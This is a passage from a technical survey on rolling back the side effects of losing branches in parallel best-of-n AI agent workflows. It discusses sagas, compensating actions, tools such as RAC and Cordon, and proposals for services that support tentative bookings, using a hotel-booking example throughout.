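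The cautious rule would also catch many harmless tools. In the applications studied, users would have to approve calls to tools that the search had flagged but that were not destructive in 83% of cases, up from 33%. A user can simply approve a harmless call, but if the call is queued instead, the branch gets only a stand-in reply. If the call was a request for the hotel's free rooms, the branch then has nothing to plan with.

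## Undoing effects after the choice

Sometimes a branch has to act before the judge chooses a winner. For example, if it needs a confirmed room before it can plan the rest of the trip, it has to book one, and the system has to cancel the booking if the branch loses.

The standard method for undoing effects comes from databases, where long transactions used to delay shorter ones by holding on to the data they were using. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed in *SAGAS* to split a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and let other work run in between. The system then guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did complete.

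### Cancelling in reverse order

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, set out the rules formally. Each step T has a partner C that cancels it. If a saga aborts after its k-th step, the full sequence is

T₁ T₂ … Tₖ Cₖ … C₂ C₁

Suppose a branch books a flight, then a room, then a late dinner to be charged to the room. If the system chooses another branch, it cancels the dinner, the room and the flight, in that order. If it cancelled the room first, it might lose the booking number it needs to cancel the dinner.

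A cancelling step reverses the meaning of the original step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state, because later work may have built on the original step. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, allows some cancelling steps to run in parallel instead of in a strict sequence.

The last step of a saga has no compensating action, because the saga is complete once that step succeeds. A saga can therefore include one irreversible action, as long as it comes last. In best-of-n, that action must also come after selection.

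Best-of-n cancels far more often than a saga does, and cancelling can itself fail. Suppose 1% of cancellations fail, independently of each other. A saga that aborts once in 20 runs and then cancels one booking leaves an unwanted booking in 0.05% of runs. Best-of-ten with one booking per branch cancels nine bookings per run and leaves at least one unwanted booking in 8.6% of runs. Microsoft advises developers to make cancelling steps safe to repeat, record their progress, and alert a person when retries don't work.

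### Three surplus rooms

Suppose four branches each make a firm booking, the judge picks one, and the hotel charges $20 for each cancellation. Cancelling the other three bookings costs $60, while the plan is worth $100 to the traveller.

If the system instead waits to book until a winner is chosen, the room may be gone. With the earlier 30% chance of success per attempt, four attempts produce a good plan 76% of the time. When every attempt books immediately, the system cancels 3.24 bookings on average, because it cancels three if any plan succeeds and all four if none does. Undoing therefore costs more than waiting whenever 3.24 times the cancellation fee exceeds $76 times the chance that a delayed booking falls through.

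| Cancellation fee | Average fees for four attempts | Undoing is cheaper only if delayed bookings fail more often than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.24 | 4% |
| $5 | $16.20 | 21% |
| $20 | $64.80 | 85% |

With free cancellation, undoing looks better at any failure rate. But if 2% of cancellations fail and each failure leaves the traveller with a $200 room charge, a cancellation costs $4 on average and the threshold rises to 17%. The table also leaves out the cost to the hotel, which can't sell the three extra rooms while the judge is deciding.

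### Finding the step that cancels

To cancel an action, software needs to know which tool reverses it and what information that tool requires. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, makes the tool's builder specify both in advance, because an action can destroy the information needed to reverse it, as deleting a database does. Each tool therefore starts with a preparation step, which for a deletion copies the tables and their rows. A reverse step can restore them until the agent's work commits. External emails and payments have no reverse step, so *CoAgent* does not run them until every agent ahead in the order has committed.

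Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, gives databases something similar from the outside by passing the agent's requests through an intermediary. It saves the original values in the same database transaction that changes them, so a crash can't leave a change without the record needed to reverse it.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds compensation to existing agents without changing their code. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then uses a language model to find another tool for the job. If that fails too, RAC cancels all the logged calls, latest first, and reports the outcome to the agent. Developers can declare that `cancel_flight` cancels `book_flight`; otherwise, RAC uses a language model to guess the pair.

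One of their tests resembles cleaning up after a losing branch. An agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, two ordinary agents each failed all three runs, although one had instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM, which plans a whole workflow and its cancellations in advance, succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. RAC averaged 15 cancelling actions where two would have been enough, perhaps because the agent kept rebooking. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a better model doesn't guarantee a clean rollback.

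Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems, RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery planned by a language model, in both time and tokens. The comparison is weaker because they had to repair SagaLLM's published code and fill in missing parts. On the group booking, RAC also used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM, though it took less than half as long. But SagaLLM failed badly on an impossible scheduling task when the researchers removed its limits, replanning ten times and making 34,000 unnecessary cancellations before giving up.

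RAC starts cancelling when something fails, so a best-of-n controller would have to trigger it for branches that succeeded but weren't chosen. A bigger obstacle is that RAC treats an action as having no side effects if it finds no tool to cancel it. The researchers explain that it would otherwise raise an error over harmless actions that no tool can undo, such as printing a line of text. But no tool can unsend an email either, so RAC could finish cleaning up three losing branches and treat the job as complete while their emails are still in the hotel's inbox.

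### What Cordon rolls back

Cordon avoids most of this by undoing only local changes. It writes file changes to a private copy that later commands in the same task can read, and holds emails and other outward actions in an outbox. At the end it checks the file changes and pending actions together, including which earlier results each pending action came from.

In *Cordon*'s main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the on-call team. Each step is normal, but the message may contain information derived from the key. If a check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages held in its outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

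The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, such as a mass deletion or a harmless-looking command that changed a sensitive settings file. An unprotected agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's developers also built the workflows, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks. None of the workflows involved choosing among branches. An ordinary email to a hotel from a losing branch would break no rule, so Cordon would stop it only if the controller told it to abort that branch.

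The paper also reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds, from 15 trials on five prepared failures, without any model calls. That figure covers only discarding local changes. It excludes the time Cordon takes to copy the working folder before running a command, which is longer for larger folders. The whole sequence took 179 milliseconds, from a step failing, through the rollback, to a check confirming that work could continue.

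Three ways of rolling back with Git took 11 to 22 milliseconds but were less complete. Two of them left a median of 73 differences behind. The third removed those but didn't restore file permissions, so work could resume in only 12 of 15 trials.

These timings don't cover emails that Cordon has already released. Cordon can only record them for audit or for a later compensating action. If Cordon crashes while running a command, a person may have to review the task, because Cordon can't determine how far the command got.

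### Four limits on tools that someone else runs

A branch's effects can't always be undone, even with a perfect log of its actions. Trofimov and Novikov describe four situations in which software that can call a tool but not control how it works can't offer a general guarantee. They derive these limits from their definitions and from long-standing results about databases, and leave formal proofs to future work.

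If the reply to a booking request never arrives, the agent doesn't know whether the booking was made, so every way of finishing the workflow may be wrong, as with the unanswered invoice payment. Abandoning the branch without cancelling may leave a booking behind. Waiting avoids a wrong choice but leaves the workflow unfinished.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran two small Llama models on 12 test workflows and dropped the service's reply after the action had gone through. The agents completed 84% of runs without the fault. In the runs they could complete, they recovered from the fault only 47% of the time. Simple retries duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Adding an idempotency key to every request reduced that only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised keys. The keys eliminated duplicates on those three services. On five services with no protection, retrying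 duplicated the action every time.

The hotel could solve this, for example, by offering a cancel command that does nothing if the booking doesn't exist. A controller could then send that command for every losing branch without knowing which bookings went through. If a delayed booking request might arrive after the cancellation, the hotel would also have to remember the cancelled reference and refuse any later request that uses it.

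Some conflicting effects cannot be undone. The usual way to repair a conflict is to undo one change and then apply the changes in a definite order, but if two branches email a hotel with different arrival times, neither email can be unsent. A third email might settle the matter, but that remedy is specific to this case. Where no such remedy exists, software can only prevent the conflict, either by ordering requests through a shared mediator or by holding the second request until the first has committed.

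**People who have already reacted.** Helland (2004), in *Why I hate the phrase “Long Running Transactions”…*, imagines booking a trip to Europe. The booking takes a London hotel past a threshold, so the hotel adds staff and orders more food. The grocer needs another delivery, and the shipping company buys more diesel. The traveller cancels two weeks later, after these businesses have already reacted to the booking.

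If the room booking and all the orders that followed from it were one transaction, cancelling the room would also undo the diesel order, which Helland considers absurd. Each business combines many customers' requests into its own decisions, and the hotel must decide for itself whether to reduce its food order. Cancelling a losing branch's room within minutes rather than after two weeks gives businesses less time to react to the booking, but it can't reverse what they have already done.

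**Several irreversible actions at once.** A saga can protect against a partly completed plan by putting the irreversible action last, but this only works if there is just one. Holding actions back doesn't remove this limit, because it applies when the controller releases the winner's queue. Suppose the winning plan contains three non-refundable purchases, and each has a 5% chance of failing. In about 9% of releases, at least one purchase goes through before another fails, leaving the traveller with part of a trip.

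Databases avoid partial commits by asking every participant to prepare first, and committing only when all of them have promised that they can. To book a trip this way, the airline and the hotel would both have to offer a prepare step. Atomix has the same limit when it releases the winning attempt's actions. Without a prepare step, the controller can reduce the damage by making refundable bookings first, then the non-refundable purchase most likely to fail.

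### Services built for cancelled work

These limits would matter less if services cooperated. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, argue that most services were built for people, who make fairly few requests and mostly mean them. Agents send many requests in parallel and later abandon a large share of them. The researchers want services to offer five things:

- Every request carries its task's identifier, which the service passes on to any other service it calls. The service can then reverse everything done under that identifier.
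- Changes are tentative until the customer confirms them, or else come with a way to compensate for them.
- A customer can make a change conditional on what the agent read earlier, so a booking goes through only if the price is still the same.
- Each operation declares whether it only reads, whether it is safe to repeat, and how to reverse it.
- The service can cheaply create private copies of its data for parallel agents, and reports any conflicts when they merge their changes.

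For the trip, each branch would book under its own identifier. The controller would confirm the winning branch's bookings and cancel everything under the other three identifiers, including requests that never got a reply. If the airline and the hotel both had to honour tentative bookings, the controller could also confirm the whole trip without the risk of ending up with only a flight or only a hotel. This would largely solve the problems of unknown outcomes and multiple irreversible actions.

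A tentative booking can be cancelled, but other people may already have reacted to it. It takes a room off sale, and a family who phones during that time goes elsewhere. Giving each branch a private copy of the reservation database would avoid that, but the hotel still has only three rooms. Four branches could each book a room in their own copies, and the conflict would appear only if they all tried to merge. Private copies work well for best-of-n because only the winner merges, though another guest may have taken the room by then.

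The five features are a proposal, and the experiments by Mraz and colleagues cover only teams of coding agents. In one experiment, agents changed code that other agents depended on, and working in parallel broke the result. A plan that ran the conflicting steps in order succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as running every step in sequence.

An earlier proposal, *NaSh* (2025), would have each service return its conditions for undoing an action along with the result. If a travel site books a flight that can be cancelled within two hours and a hotel that can be cancelled within 24, it would report a deadline of two hours. A controller would then know how long the judge has to decide. A service that could reverse the action but not refund the payment would report that too.

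### Who would pay

Mraz and colleagues don't say who would pay for these features. The service's developers would have to write and test a reversal for each operation, and the service would have to store the tentative changes and keep stock off sale, but most of the benefit would go to the people running the agents.

How long a service should keep a tentative change is also an open question. Agent tasks can run for hours, so a short limit would cancel legitimate work, while a long one would keep stock off sale. If each trip search holds three surplus rooms for half an hour, 20 searches a day take up 30 room-hours, equivalent to keeping more than one room off sale all day.

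A hotel could charge for abandoned bookings, as Delta already charges travel agencies for duplicate ones. The operator would then pay the cost c in the formula for the best number of attempts and have a reason to run fewer. Without a charge, the hotel might block agents.

Parts of the proposal already exist. Stripe accepts idempotency keys, Duffel offers flight reservations that expire, and HCP Terraform rejects outdated plans. But each company has its own rules, so developers have to learn them one service at a time.

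The common interface, MCP, covers much less. Besides its hints, it has had an experimental feature since November 2025 called tasks, which gives the caller a reference for checking on a long-running request. This helps when a reply goes missing, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that the reference can also go missing before it reaches the caller, and that cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has done. RAC's developers extended MCP with their own label for naming a cancelling tool.

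Someone other than the service can rate how reversible its tools are. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that rates 536 tools on 20 servers, and they tested a guard based on it on 2,158 recorded agent runs. The guard asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing did so in 18 of them. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But the registry covers a tiny fraction of the 98,291 tools in the MCP census, and a rating doesn't ensure that a hotel will accept a cancellation.
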